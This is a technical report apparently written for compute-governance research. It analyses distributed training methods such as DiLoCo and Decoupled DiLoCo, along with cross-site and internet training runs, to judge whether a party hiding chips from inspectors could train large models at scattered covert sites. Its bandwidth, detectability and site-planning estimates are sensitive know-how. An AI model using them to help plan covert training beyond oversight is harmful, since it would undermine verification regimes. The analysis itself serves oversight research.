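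Other DiLoCo models have done about as well as synchronous ones on simple benchmarks. Sarfi and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter DiLoCo model, for example, scored 60% on the easy science questions, compared with 58% for synchronous training. But they tested it only after the first stage of training, so their results don't rule out problems at later stages. Most DiLoCo studies have the same limitation.

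### Tests with 16 to 128 replicas

Sarfi and colleagues also tested, with H = 50, more replicas than Charles and colleagues did. The last column of the table gives the compute SparseLoCo would need to match synchronous training, estimated from the fitted relation above.

| Parameters | Replicas | Synchronous loss | DiLoCo loss | Best SparseLoCo loss | Compute needed by SparseLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
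| 512 million | 8 | 2.69 | 2.81 | 2.78 | 2.0 times |
| 512 million | 16 | 2.69 | 2.87 | 2.80 | 2.3 times |
| 512 million | 32 | 2.69 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 4.0 times |
| 2 billion | 16 | 2.34 | 2.37 | 2.36 | 1.2 times |

Extra replicas carry a heavy penalty for the smaller model. The penalty is much lower for the larger model, which supports the finding that it shrinks with size. Because the losses are rounded to two decimals, the larger model's extra compute could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

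Hiding the exchanges can also raise the loss more as replicas are added. *LACCO* (2026) compares several versions of DiLoCo on a 134-million-parameter model. In one of them, Eager DiLoCo, each replica uses its own pseudo-gradient while it waits for the average. With two replicas, its loss was 2.946, almost the same as DiLoCo's 2.941. With 16, it was 3.445, compared with 3.143 for DiLoCo. The method introduced in *LACCO* keeps the replicas' updates identical, and its loss stayed within 1% of DiLoCo's throughout.

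Two 2026 studies from Montreal tried to reduce the penalty. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) changed how the sites combine their pseudo-gradients. Their method, IsoLoCo, splits the averaged pseudo-gradient for each weight matrix into separate directions and gives them equal strength, so that a few don't dominate. In tests with up to 128 replicas, its advantage over DiLoCo grew with the number of replicas. It narrowed the gap to synchronous training but didn't generally close it.

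In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) study the optimiser each replica runs on its own. They point out that AdamW can make training worse even if the replicas exchange data after every step. AdamW divides each weight's change by the size of its recent gradients, so in the simplest case only the gradient's sign matters. Suppose two replicas have gradients of 3 and −1 for the same weight. Synchronous training would average these to 1 and move the weight. If each replica converts its gradient to a sign first, the results are 1 and −1, which cancel out.

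Small batches worsen the problem because AdamW's estimate of the usual gradient size becomes noisier. Belilovsky and colleagues found that averaging over more steps helps. Two newer optimisers, SOAP and SPlus, also handled extra replicas better. With 96 replicas, their loss penalty relative to synchronous training was up to 6 percentage points smaller than that of existing methods. As in the earlier studies, the penalty shrank as the models and their training data grew.

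No published scaling test combines a very large model with many replicas. Charles and colleagues trained their 10-billion-parameter model with at most four replicas, and Horoi and colleagues compared worker counts using a model with 178 million parameters. Rahman's estimates for covert runs extrapolate from measurements with at most 16 replicas to as many as 250 times that number.

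## Runs that were split across sites, 2023 to 2026

Developers have already split much larger training runs between sites than those in these scaling tests. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on regulating such runs, separates companies that join up their own data centres from communities that train over the internet. The companies have private fibre and exchange gradients at every step. The communities mostly have ordinary internet connections, so they compress their updates and usually exchange them less often. Someone hiding chips from inspectors would control the machines as a company does, but probably wouldn't have new fibre between them.

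### Companies that join their data centres

Google trained the first Gemini models, released in 2023, on TPUs in several data centres. It arranged the TPUs in "superpods" of 4,096 chips, kept each replica of the model inside one superpod and combined the gradients from all the superpods at every step. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), Google later split Gemini 2.5's training between nearby buildings in the same way. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, its large model of early 2025. These runs show that synchronous training across sites is good enough for leading models. Neither company has said how far apart the sites were, how fast the links were or how much the distance slowed training.

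The clearest measurement comes from Nvidia, which in 2025 trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, first in one data centre in Chicago and then split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. Utilisation was 51% with one site and 49% with two, so splitting the run slowed training by about 4%. The same slowdown would lengthen the 146-day baseline run to 152 days.

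A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel to the other site and back, which is short compared with a training step of several seconds. The amount of data is the bigger problem, and Nvidia's software reduces it by doing the all-reduce in three stages. The chips at each site first add up their own gradients. The sites then exchange only these totals, and each site distributes the result to its chips. The software also sends the gradients in chunks while the chips compute the rest.

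Because the two sites stayed in lockstep, the method should cause no statistical loss. But Nvidia, which sells the chips and network equipment, did not publish the speed of the link, so the test gives little idea of how much a poorer connection would slow training.

In May 2025, Microsoft said that the network between its data centres could carry up to 400 terabits per second (Tbit/s) and would let several regions train one model. If two sites had all that capacity to themselves, they could exchange Llama 3.1 405B's 810 GB of gradients in about 16 milliseconds, plus the signal's travel time. Microsoft has not published the efficiency of a run on this network.

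### Meta's runs across buildings

*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has trained on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings since Llama 4. The links between buildings have a third to an eighth of the bandwidth the machines could use if they all sent data at once. Meta therefore divides the training data between buildings and keeps each pipeline and tensor group inside one building. Only 11.3% of the traffic crosses between buildings, and 99% of that traffic arrives within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building.

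These buildings are fairly close together. Meta expects future runs to need millions of GPUs in different regions, some more than 200 km apart, so Li, Golden and colleagues tested longer distances. They connected H100 clusters through up to 500 km of coiled fibre and switched off some of the links to reduce bandwidth.

The best way to split a run depended on the model. With links at a sixteenth of full bandwidth, a 17-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token trained 28% faster when each cluster trained its own replica on part of the data than when the clusters formed a pipeline. For a 40-billion-parameter "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its subnetworks, or experts, for each token, the pipeline was 49% faster. Replicas have to exchange gradients for every expert, while the activations passed along a pipeline stay the same size however many experts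 there are. Dividing the data between replicas is therefore a poor default for models with many experts, at least when the replicas exchange full gradients at every step.

Distance can also slow training more than Nvidia's result suggests. Li, Golden and colleagues simulated a delay of 1 millisecond, equivalent to about 200 km of fibre, with 1,024 GPUs passing gradients around a ring. Training slowed sharply because each hand-over carried so little data that the delays took up most of the exchange time. Adding up gradients within each site first, as Nvidia did, avoids many of these delays. Long links can also lose more data. Meta's links between regions lose more than 20 times as many packets as those inside a building.

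Much of this depends on choosing good settings. In tests and simulations, planning software by Li, Golden and colleagues found set-ups that ran up to 65% faster than Meta's production settings.

They considered only methods that leave the training calculation unchanged, so that the engineers developing the models would have no extra source of errors to investigate. This excludes DiLoCo and its successors, and a company that can afford fibre has little reason to accept the statistical loss that comes with those methods.

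### Epoch AI's design for 23 sites

Epoch AI has worked out how large and spread out a synchronous training run could be. Its October 2025 design would put data centres near 23 gas power stations in the eastern half of the United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connect them with 4,800 km of fibre. The data centres would draw 10 gigawatts in total and house about 3.7 million GPUs. In about 100 days they could do 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much as xAI used for Grok 4, the largest run at the time.

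The example model has 72 trillion parameters and uses 4 trillion of them for each token. Training takes about 1.8 million steps, so each step can last 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows 5% of that, or roughly a quarter of a second, for exchanging gradients.

Light travels through a kilometre of fibre in about 5 microseconds, so a signal needs 24 milliseconds to get around the network. At two bytes each, the gradients come to 144 terabytes. Sending them takes about 190 milliseconds if neighbouring sites have links of 6,000 Tbit/s in each direction. The exchange then fits in about 220 milliseconds. Even if computing stops during each exchange, the run takes only five days longer than it would at one site.

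Each link would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Yet Epoch AI estimates the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Most of the money goes on digging the trench, and one trench can hold all 120 fibre pairs that a link needs.

The weakest assumption is probably the batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, about 17 times the largest that DeepSeek-V3 used. Epoch AI extrapolated this size from much smaller runs. If such a large batch wasted data, training would need smaller batches and more frequent exchanges, and the links would have to be faster still. The design is also an untested calculation. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites and to link distant ones only when they cannot get enough power in one place.

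A hidden network could be far smaller but would still need unusually fast links. Under the same 5% limit, training a model like Llama 3.1 405B with 6.2-second steps would need more than 20 Tbit/s between neighbouring sites. Even if the exchange overlapped completely with computing, it would need about 1 Tbit/s, far more than ordinary links between sites carry. Laying that much fibre takes permits and construction crews, and leasing it creates contracts that investigators could find. Synchronous training therefore suits declared data centres, or hidden sites very close together, better than a widely scattered stock of chips.

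### INTELLECT-1

After its OpenDiLoCo tests, Prime Intellect carried out a full training run over the internet, which took 42 days in October and November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Thirty contributors provided machines with eight H100s each, in up to eight data centres on three continents. The run began with four machines and used up to 14 (112 chips) at once.

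The machines used DiLoCo with H = 100 and sent pseudo-gradients as 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Exchanging a hundred times less often and sending a quarter as much each time cut the traffic by a factor of 400. Links between machines ran at 0.5 to 4 Gbit/s. Each round took 38 minutes of computing, then an exchange whose length depended on where the machines were.

| Location of the machines | Median exchange | Share of time spent computing | Utilisation |
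|---|---|---|---|
| No exchanges, for comparison | – | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 s | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 s | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 s | 83.0% | 36.0% |

Training thus lost about 4% of its time when the machines were all in one country and 17% when they were spread over three continents. At 17%, the 146-day baseline run would take 176 days, before any statistical loss. With a longer round of H = 500, the same 469-second exchange would have taken only 4% of the time, but Jaghouar and colleagues chose H = 100 as a cautious value.

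Fast internet links could also suddenly become slow for no apparent reason, so the software kept measuring the links and rearranged the ring to avoid the worst ones. It dropped any machine that sent no signal for six seconds. When a new machine joined, the others usually stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model, because letting them continue caused small jumps in the new machine's loss.

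In Google DeepMind's small tests, DiLoCo worked well despite missed exchanges and changing numbers of replicas. INTELLECT-1 mostly did too, but when 4 of its 12 machines dropped out at once, training became so unstable that the team went back to a saved copy. A hidden operation that lost several sites at once might have to do the same.

The finished model was somewhat weaker than comparable ones trained on single clusters. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, while Meta's first LLaMA models, also trained on about a trillion tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short texts, it scored 72%, below both. The models were trained on different data, so the training method may not explain the gap.

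### Why reinforcement learning tolerates slow links

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program scores its answers, and training makes the better answers more likely. In 2025, Prime Intellect spread most of this work across separate sites (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). The company started with QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it on maths and programming problems.

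One trusted cluster computed all the weight updates. It sent each new set of weights to volunteers' machines around the world, which used them to generate answers and sent the answers back. Other computers checked that those machines had used the right weights, and the cluster used 4,096 accepted answers for its next update.

The volunteers' machines never had to exchange data with each other. They received 62 GB of weights and returned only text. Even at 10,000 tokens each, all 4,096 answers would total about 160 MB at four bytes per token. A slow machine sent fewer answers, so nobody waited for it to finish an equal share.

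The weights can also be slightly out of date, because an answer from the previous step's model is still a real attempt at the problem and its score is just as valid. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training with weights up to four steps old matched the progress of synchronous training. The cluster could therefore keep working while new weights were being sent. In the main run, sending them took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second, and overlapped almost perfectly with the cluster's processing of a set of answers, which took about 21 minutes.

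In pretraining, by contrast, every replica has to take part in the all-reduce. In INTELLECT-2, generating answers took about 4.5 times as much computing as updating the weights, so more than 80% of the computing needed no all-reduce. Jaghouar and colleagues expect that share to grow as models attempt harder problems and fail more of them.

The run is good evidence that slow links can support this kind of training, though the updates still needed a cluster with fast links, and larger models take longer to send. At the speeds in this run, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take 7.5 hours to arrive. At 10 Gbit/s they would take 27 minutes. The run is weak evidence about how much a model can learn from such training, because QwQ-32B's score on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose only from 76.6% to 78.8%. The model had already had a lot of reinforcement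 learning, so there was less left to gain.

### INTELLECT-3 used a single cluster

Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-3, was larger, but the company trained it on one cluster rather than across several sites. It has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the training ran on 512 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, and took two months. Links of 400 Gbit/s connected the machines. Instead of pretraining a model, Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and added fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

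INTELLECT-3 was trained on one cluster, so it gives no evidence about training across sites. It suggests that even a company known for scattered training prefers one cluster when it can get one. The company may have chosen one cluster for convenience, since its software can also generate answers across several clusters.

The cluster had only about half as many chips as a site whose cooling equipment could be mistaken for a hospital's. Someone with a hidden stock of chips and an openly available model could therefore do reinforcement learning on this scale at one small site, without the complications of splitting the run.

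### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) reported the largest pretraining run over the internet up to that point. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Anyone with eight of Nvidia's B200s, the generation after the H100, could take part and earn rewards through a blockchain. At least 70 did so over the run. Each round used the work of up to 20 replicas, and 16.9 on average.

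The replicas used SparseLoCo with H = 30 and sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers in their pseudo-gradients. Each number sent took 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position. Sending all 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each would have taken about 146 times as many bits. The machines uploaded their updates to commercial cloud storage and downloaded the others' updates from there, so they never needed a direct connection to each other. This would be convenient for a secret operation, though the storage company would have records of the traffic.

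Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of exchange, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. The figure for INTELLECT-1's worldwide set-up was 83%, with a model one-seventh the size.

The published link speeds are hard to reconcile with this result. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Even after 146-fold compression, each replica sends about 2 GB, and in a round with 20 replicas each one downloads that much from the other 19. This would take about ten minutes at 500 megabits per second, and computing would take up only about two-thirds of the time. If the limits were in megabytes per second, not megabits, the download would take about 75 seconds, close to the reported figure. The run probably had links of several Gbit/s, which a business can buy but few homes have.

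Despite the 94.5% figure, the chips ran well below full speed. Each replica processed about 11.8 million tokens in its 20 minutes. At six operations per parameter per token, each B200 performed about 530 trillion FLOP per second, roughly a quarter of its rated speed for 16-bit numbers. INTELLECT-1's H100s ran at 36–41% of theirs. One cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could have completed the Covenant-72B run in two weeks.

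The model is nevertheless about as good as older models trained on single clusters. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.5% for LLM360 K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that used slightly more compute, and 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which used nearly twice as much. It did worse than both on HellaSwag. After further training on conversations and example answers, it was better than K2's chat version at following instructions (65% against 46%) but worse at school maths problems (64% against 79%).

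These comparisons can't measure the statistical loss. Covenant-72B had newer training data than LLaMA-2, which dates from 2023, as the newsletter *ImportAI 449* noted. Its training also ended with higher-quality text that included example instructions, code and maths. Better data could easily hide a 20% or 30% loss in efficiency. Measuring the loss would take a second run with the same data on one cluster, and nobody has published one at this size.

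When the loss stopped falling late in training, the team reduced the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65. It also extended the training schedule because fewer machines took part than planned.

### How the runs compare

The table includes one more internet run, Psyche Consilience, which trained a 40-billion-parameter model with DeMo. For pretraining over the internet, the last column gives the average score on seven standard tests that Lidin and colleagues ran the same way on every model. The compute figures for these runs and their baselines count six operations per parameter per token.

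| Run | Compute or chips | Sites | Links | Compared with a central baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 2023 | Groups of 4,096 TPUs | Several data centres | Google's own network, speed unpublished | No comparison published |
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | Unpublished | Several clusters | Unpublished | No comparison published |
| Nvidia's test, 2025 | 3,072 GPUs | 2, about 1,000 km apart | Speed unpublished, 21 ms round trip | 96% of the speed |
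| Meta, since Llama 4 | Over 100,000 GPUs | Several buildings | 1/3 to 1/8 of full bandwidth | No comparison published |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 machines on three continents | 0.5–4 Gbit/s | 58%; LLaMA-2-7B, with 8 × 10^22 FLOP, scored 61% |
| Psyche Consilience, 2025 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Unpublished number, over the internet | Internet | 49%; K2, with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, scored 69% |
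| INTELLECT-2, 2025 | Unpublished | One cluster and volunteers' machines | About 0.6 Gbit/s | No central run for comparison |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Up to 20 replicas at a time | Stated as 0.5 Gbit/s, probably several | 70%; K2, with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, scored 69% |

Consilience did worse than INTELLECT-1 despite using about five times the compute, and its MMLU score of 24% is no better than guessing. Its data and settings may have contributed to this as much as DeMo did. Still, the wide range of results is a reason not to treat Covenant-72B as typical. A developer that had only one attempt at a secret run could end up with a model as weak as Consilience.

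### The gap to the largest training runs

Covenant-72B would have needed about 210 times as much compute to reach 10^26 FLOP. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* put the largest internet runs at about a thousandth of the compute of leading models such as Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest models has recently grown about fivefold a year, and its *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a similar rate, four- to fivefold, for 2010 to 2024. If the recent growth continued through 2026, the largest run would now be at about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 5,000 times Covenant-72B. The gap is smaller for some well-known models, such as GPT-5, which used about 140 times as much compute as Covenant-72B by the estimate that Rahman cites.

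Internet runs have grown faster, about twentyfold a year since 2020. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with about $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin's network has, could reach about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

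Epoch AI is less worried about bandwidth. It calculates that INTELLECT-1's links could have supported a model eight times as large if the run had sent 4-bit numbers, and only a quarter of them. If the training text grew in proportion, as is usual, the larger model would take 64 times the compute. Exchanging data while the chips compute would allow another fourfold increase. Together, these changes would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25 on the same connections. Covenant-72B, trained since then, is about seven times as large as INTELLECT-1 but used hardly any more text, so it tested the larger messages but not the full increase in compute.

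The gap mostly reflects how many chips people contributed, so it is a poor guide to what a government could do. Covenant-72B used about 135 B200s in an average round, while Meta has used more than 100,000 GPUs in one job. A government with twenty hidden sites of 5,000 chips each would have hundreds of times as many chips as Covenant-72B. It could also choose its own links and, unlike the organisers of an open network, would not have to check participants' work for cheating. The compute totals for leading models may also include a good deal of reinforcement learning, much of which tolerates slow links.

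Other differences make the internet runs look better than they should. Epoch AI estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B did about 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second, roughly 1/300 the rate of a leading data centre. But the batch sizes and round times published by Lidin and colleagues imply only about 8 × 10^16, even with all 20 replicas. At that rate, the data centre would be nearly 4,000 times as fast.

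A FLOP count also doesn't measure the statistical efficiency lost when training is split across replicas. Epoch AI estimates from the DiLoCo scaling tests that eight replicas need 1.5 times as much compute as one to reach the same result. The losses at 2.4 billion parameters imply a smaller factor of 1.34. Epoch AI extrapolates to a factor of six for 10,000 replicas, but no run has come close to testing that figure. Twenty large sites would need far fewer replicas, and by the same extrapolation, twenty replicas would need about 1.8 times the compute of one.

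## Mixed chips and distant sites in one run, 2026

INTELLECT-1 used only H100s, and Covenant-72B required every participant to have B200s, so the replicas in each run finished their rounds at about the same time. With mixed chips, they would finish at different times, and under DiLoCo an H100 site would spend more than half of every round waiting for a site with A100s. In April 2026, Google published a version of DiLoCo in which no replica waits for another.

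### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) builds on Streaming DiLoCo, in which replicas exchange the model in fragments while they keep training. In the paper's tests, the model has 24 fragments and each is exchanged every 24 steps, so one exchange starts at every step. Each exchange has two steps to finish.

Streaming DiLoCo combines the fragments with an all-reduce among the replicas, which can't finish without the slowest one. Decoupled DiLoCo has a central synchroniser instead, a program that runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared weights and the outer optimiser's momentum. An exchange works like this:

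1. Each replica trains on its own data at its own speed. After every step it tells the synchroniser how many steps it has taken, and how many tokens it has processed, since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the synchroniser waits until at least K replicas have reported. K is called the quorum, and Google usually set it to 1.
3. The synchroniser waits a little longer, for a grace period, so that other replicas can join in.
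4. It fetches the fragment from every replica that has reported, works out their pseudo-gradients and merges them.
5. It makes the outer update and sends the new fragment to all the replicas, which overwrite their own copies and carry on.

A slow chip therefore delays only its own replica, because the synchroniser goes ahead without it. Distance matters less because the data travels while the chips compute. But a slow link could still delay the merge. The quorum counts short status messages, which arrive quickly even over a poor connection, so a replica can be counted before its link has delivered the fragment.

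The grace period uses time that would otherwise go to waste:

spare time = 2 × (step time) − (time to reach the quorum + transfer time)

Suppose a step takes 10 seconds, the first replica reports after 2 seconds and the transfer takes 6. The exchange has 20 seconds to finish, which leaves 12 spare. The synchroniser can spend most of that time waiting for more replicas while every chip keeps working. In Google's tests, it waited up to about one step.

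Replicas of different speeds will have done different amounts of work by the time of a merge, so the synchroniser gives each one a weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Suppose a fast replica has taken 24 steps of 1 million tokens each, and a slow one has taken 12 steps of the same size. Their weights are 24 and 12, in proportion to their tokens. If the slow replica instead takes 24 steps of half a million tokens, it still processes 12 million tokens, but its weight drops to 6. The second factor gives more weight to progress made in fewer, larger steps, because larger batches give less noisy gradients.

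Because the replicas' pseudo-gradients point in such different directions, their plain average is much shorter than any one of them. Decoupled DiLoCo therefore averages the lengths and the directions separately. For two pseudo-gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), the plain average is (0.5, 0.5), with a length of 0.71. Separate averaging gives (0.71, 0.71), with a length of 1. The method made little difference to text scores with eight replicas, but with 16 it raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text benchmarks and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image benchmarks.

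When a replica is too late for a merge, the new fragment overwrites the work that replica has done on its own copy. The lost steps still count as useful in goodput, so 100% goodput means only that the chips were busy.

The synchroniser also has to keep running. Google divides it into as many parts as there are replicas, and the design assumes that a part survives when its replica fails. That assumption is reasonable in Google's data centres, but in a hidden network, a power cut or a raid could take out a whole site, including any part of the synchroniser there. The operator would probably want to keep all the parts at one or two reliable sites.

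### The test on two kinds of TPU

Google trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens, using four replicas on one kind of TPU and four on another. The slowest replicas were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers artificially varied the speeds by a further 10%. The scores are averages over seven text benchmarks and seven image benchmarks.

| Rule | Goodput | Text | Images |
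|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight replicas | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one (K = 1), no grace period | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one (K = 1), with the grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Waiting for every replica wasted about a sixth of the chips' time. The natural speed difference explains roughly half of that. If half the replicas run at 82% of the others' speed, the fast half is idle 18% of the time, so goodput is 91%.

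Without a grace period, the chips were always busy, but most merges included only one replica's work. The model was clearly worse, and its image score fell by almost a third. The grace period let more replicas contribute to each merge and brought the scores back to about where they had been. The text score ended higher and the image score lower, but both differences are small enough to be noise.

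The scores for waiting for all eight replicas exactly match those of an ordinary eight-replica run elsewhere in the paper, so Google probably reused them. The comparison would still be valid, because when every replica waits for the others, chip speed changes how long training takes but hardly changes what the model learns.

It is less clear which chips Google used. The paper's text names the TPU v5e and v5p, but the caption to the results names the v6e and v5p. Douillard's (2026) announcement of the method, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, also names the v6e and v5p, which makes that pair more likely. The v5e is smaller and cheaper than the v5p, while the v6e belongs to a later generation, so the two versions differ even on which chip was slower.

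The bigger limitation is that the replicas were nearly equal. Google adjusted the number of chips in each replica to allow for the chips' different amounts of memory. That left an 18% difference between whole replicas, which is much easier to handle than the 2.2-fold difference between an H100 and an A100.

If one site had H100s and another had the same number of A100s, and both used the same batch size, the H100 site would take about 11 steps for every 5 at the A100 site. A grace period of at most one step couldn't cover that gap, so the A100 site would probably miss many merges and lose much of its work, even though its goodput would stay at 100%.

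The operator could give the A100 site a smaller batch, so that its steps took as long as the H100 site's. That site would then process 31% of the tokens but get only 17% of the weight under Google's formula. Or the operator could put 2.2 times as many A100s in a replica, which is similar to what Google did. A company can usually arrange its replicas that way, but someone with a fixed number of old chips at each hidden site may not be able to.

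### Simulated failures

Google's strongest claims for the method are about chip failures. Its researchers wrote a simulator in which chips fail at random. When a chip fails, the simulator removes the group of chips around it and returns the group after a delay. It records these events as a "tape". Real chips then train a model, with replicas failing and returning at the steps listed on the tape. The benchmark scores therefore come from real training, while the goodput figures come from the simulator.

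The table gives goodput if each chip fails once a year on average. "Elastic" training is synchronous but can continue with fewer chips after a failure.

| Simulated chips | Synchronous | Elastic synchronous | Decoupled, 8 replicas | Decoupled, 16 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

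With 1.2 million chips, one fails about every 26 seconds. Elastic training has to pause the whole cluster each time, while a decoupled run pauses one replica. The decoupled run therefore reaches 88% goodput against 58% for elastic training, which would make it about 1.5 times as fast. The chart in Douillard's announcement compares 88% with 27%, the figure for synchronous training that can't drop failed chips. Google already uses elastic training, so 58% is the fairer baseline.

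The failures did not visibly harm the model. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text both with and without failures, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training without failures.

But these gains would be much smaller for a chip stock of the size a government might hide. Meta's Prometheus cluster had one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, or more than five years per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would fail about as often as 19,000 of Google's simulated ones. Douillard, Rush and colleagues give a rule of thumb that eight replicas match the goodput of a single elastic cluster with an eighth of the chips. An elastic cluster of 19,000 simulated chips would therefore reach about 98% goodput, like eight replicas with 150,000 chips in total, so decoupling could add at most 2 points.

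That is probably too optimistic about elastic training outside Google. The simulator assumes the cluster can reorganise itself within tens of seconds, and Meta's actual goodput in pre-training was just over 85%. Repairs at hidden sites would also take longer. Even so, a scattered operation would gain far more from not having to wait for slow chips and links than from surviving failures.

### Replicas that leave and rejoin

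After a short interruption, a replica resumes with slightly old weights and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a long one, it copies the weights and optimiser state from a healthy replica, stores the updates that arrive during the copy, and applies them once the copy finishes. The other replicas keep training meanwhile, whereas in INTELLECT-1 they usually had to stop.

The copy has to arrive within 24 steps, or the other replicas have to wait. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the weights and records come to 600 GB at two bytes per number. With 10-second steps, 24 steps last four minutes, so the link would have to carry 20 Gbit/s on top of its normal traffic. At 1 Gbit/s, the copy would take 80 minutes. An operator with slow links could allow more time, but the returning replica would start from older weights.

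Because replicas can come and go, a run can borrow chips that are free for only part of the day. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this with a 2-billion-parameter model and 128 billion tokens. Four replicas trained throughout, and 1 to 12 more joined for half the total work. The researchers also simulated ordinary training with the same borrowed chips. Times are relative to a run without borrowed chips.

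| Extra chips | Time by arithmetic | Decoupled DiLoCo | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.900 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 0.833 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 100% | 0.750 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 300% | 0.625 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The second column is simple arithmetic. If half the work runs at normal speed and the other half at s times that speed, the time is

0.5 + 0.5/s

With twice the chips, that gives 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the 146-day baseline run would take 110 days. All four of Google's results match the formula to within rounding. Nothing in the paper indicates that anyone timed these runs, so the figures are probably calculated on the assumption that borrowing chips adds no delay. A real run would almost certainly lose some time when replicas joined and left, so the figures are best read as a lower limit on training time.

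The models were actually trained, and borrowing barely raised their loss. The loss was 0.08% higher than without borrowing when the number of replicas doubled, and 0.23% higher when it quadrupled to 16.

### How good the models were

With eight replicas and no failures, Decoupled DiLoCo scored about the same as ordinary training on text at every size Google compared. Its image scores were slightly but consistently lower.

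| Parameters | Tokens | Text, ordinary | Text, decoupled | Images, ordinary | Images, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

More training seems to remove the gap. After 1.3 trillion tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 64.9 on text and 52.1 on images, compared with 64.5 and 50.6 for ordinary training.

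Benchmark scores are an imprecise measure of statistical loss, though. By the relation Charles and colleagues fitted, making up for a 1% higher loss takes about 23% more compute, and noise in these averages could easily hide a difference in loss that small. The results are good evidence that splitting a run into eight loosely connected replicas doesn't ruin a model, but they don't show that it needs no extra compute.

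Google also checked for the kind of damage that Acker and colleagues reported. It gave three versions of the 5-billion-parameter model the same further training.

| First stage of training | General knowledge | Several languages | School maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.4 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Decoupled | 18.6 | 43.3 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
| Decoupled, with simulated failures | 18.3 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

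The decoupled models did somewhat worse on general knowledge and better on maths. With only one model of each kind, it is hard to say how much of either difference is real, but there was nothing like the collapse to random guessing that Acker and colleagues saw. This makes it more likely that their result came from their particular set-up.

### Eight replicas in four regions

In a separate test of training over long distances, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight replicas across four regions of the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. According to Douillard, the links between the regions carried 2–5 Gbit/s, which existing internet connections between data centres can usually provide.

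The training steps took about as long as they did with all eight replicas in one data centre. Each exchange took longer but still finished within a single step, so the chips never waited for it.

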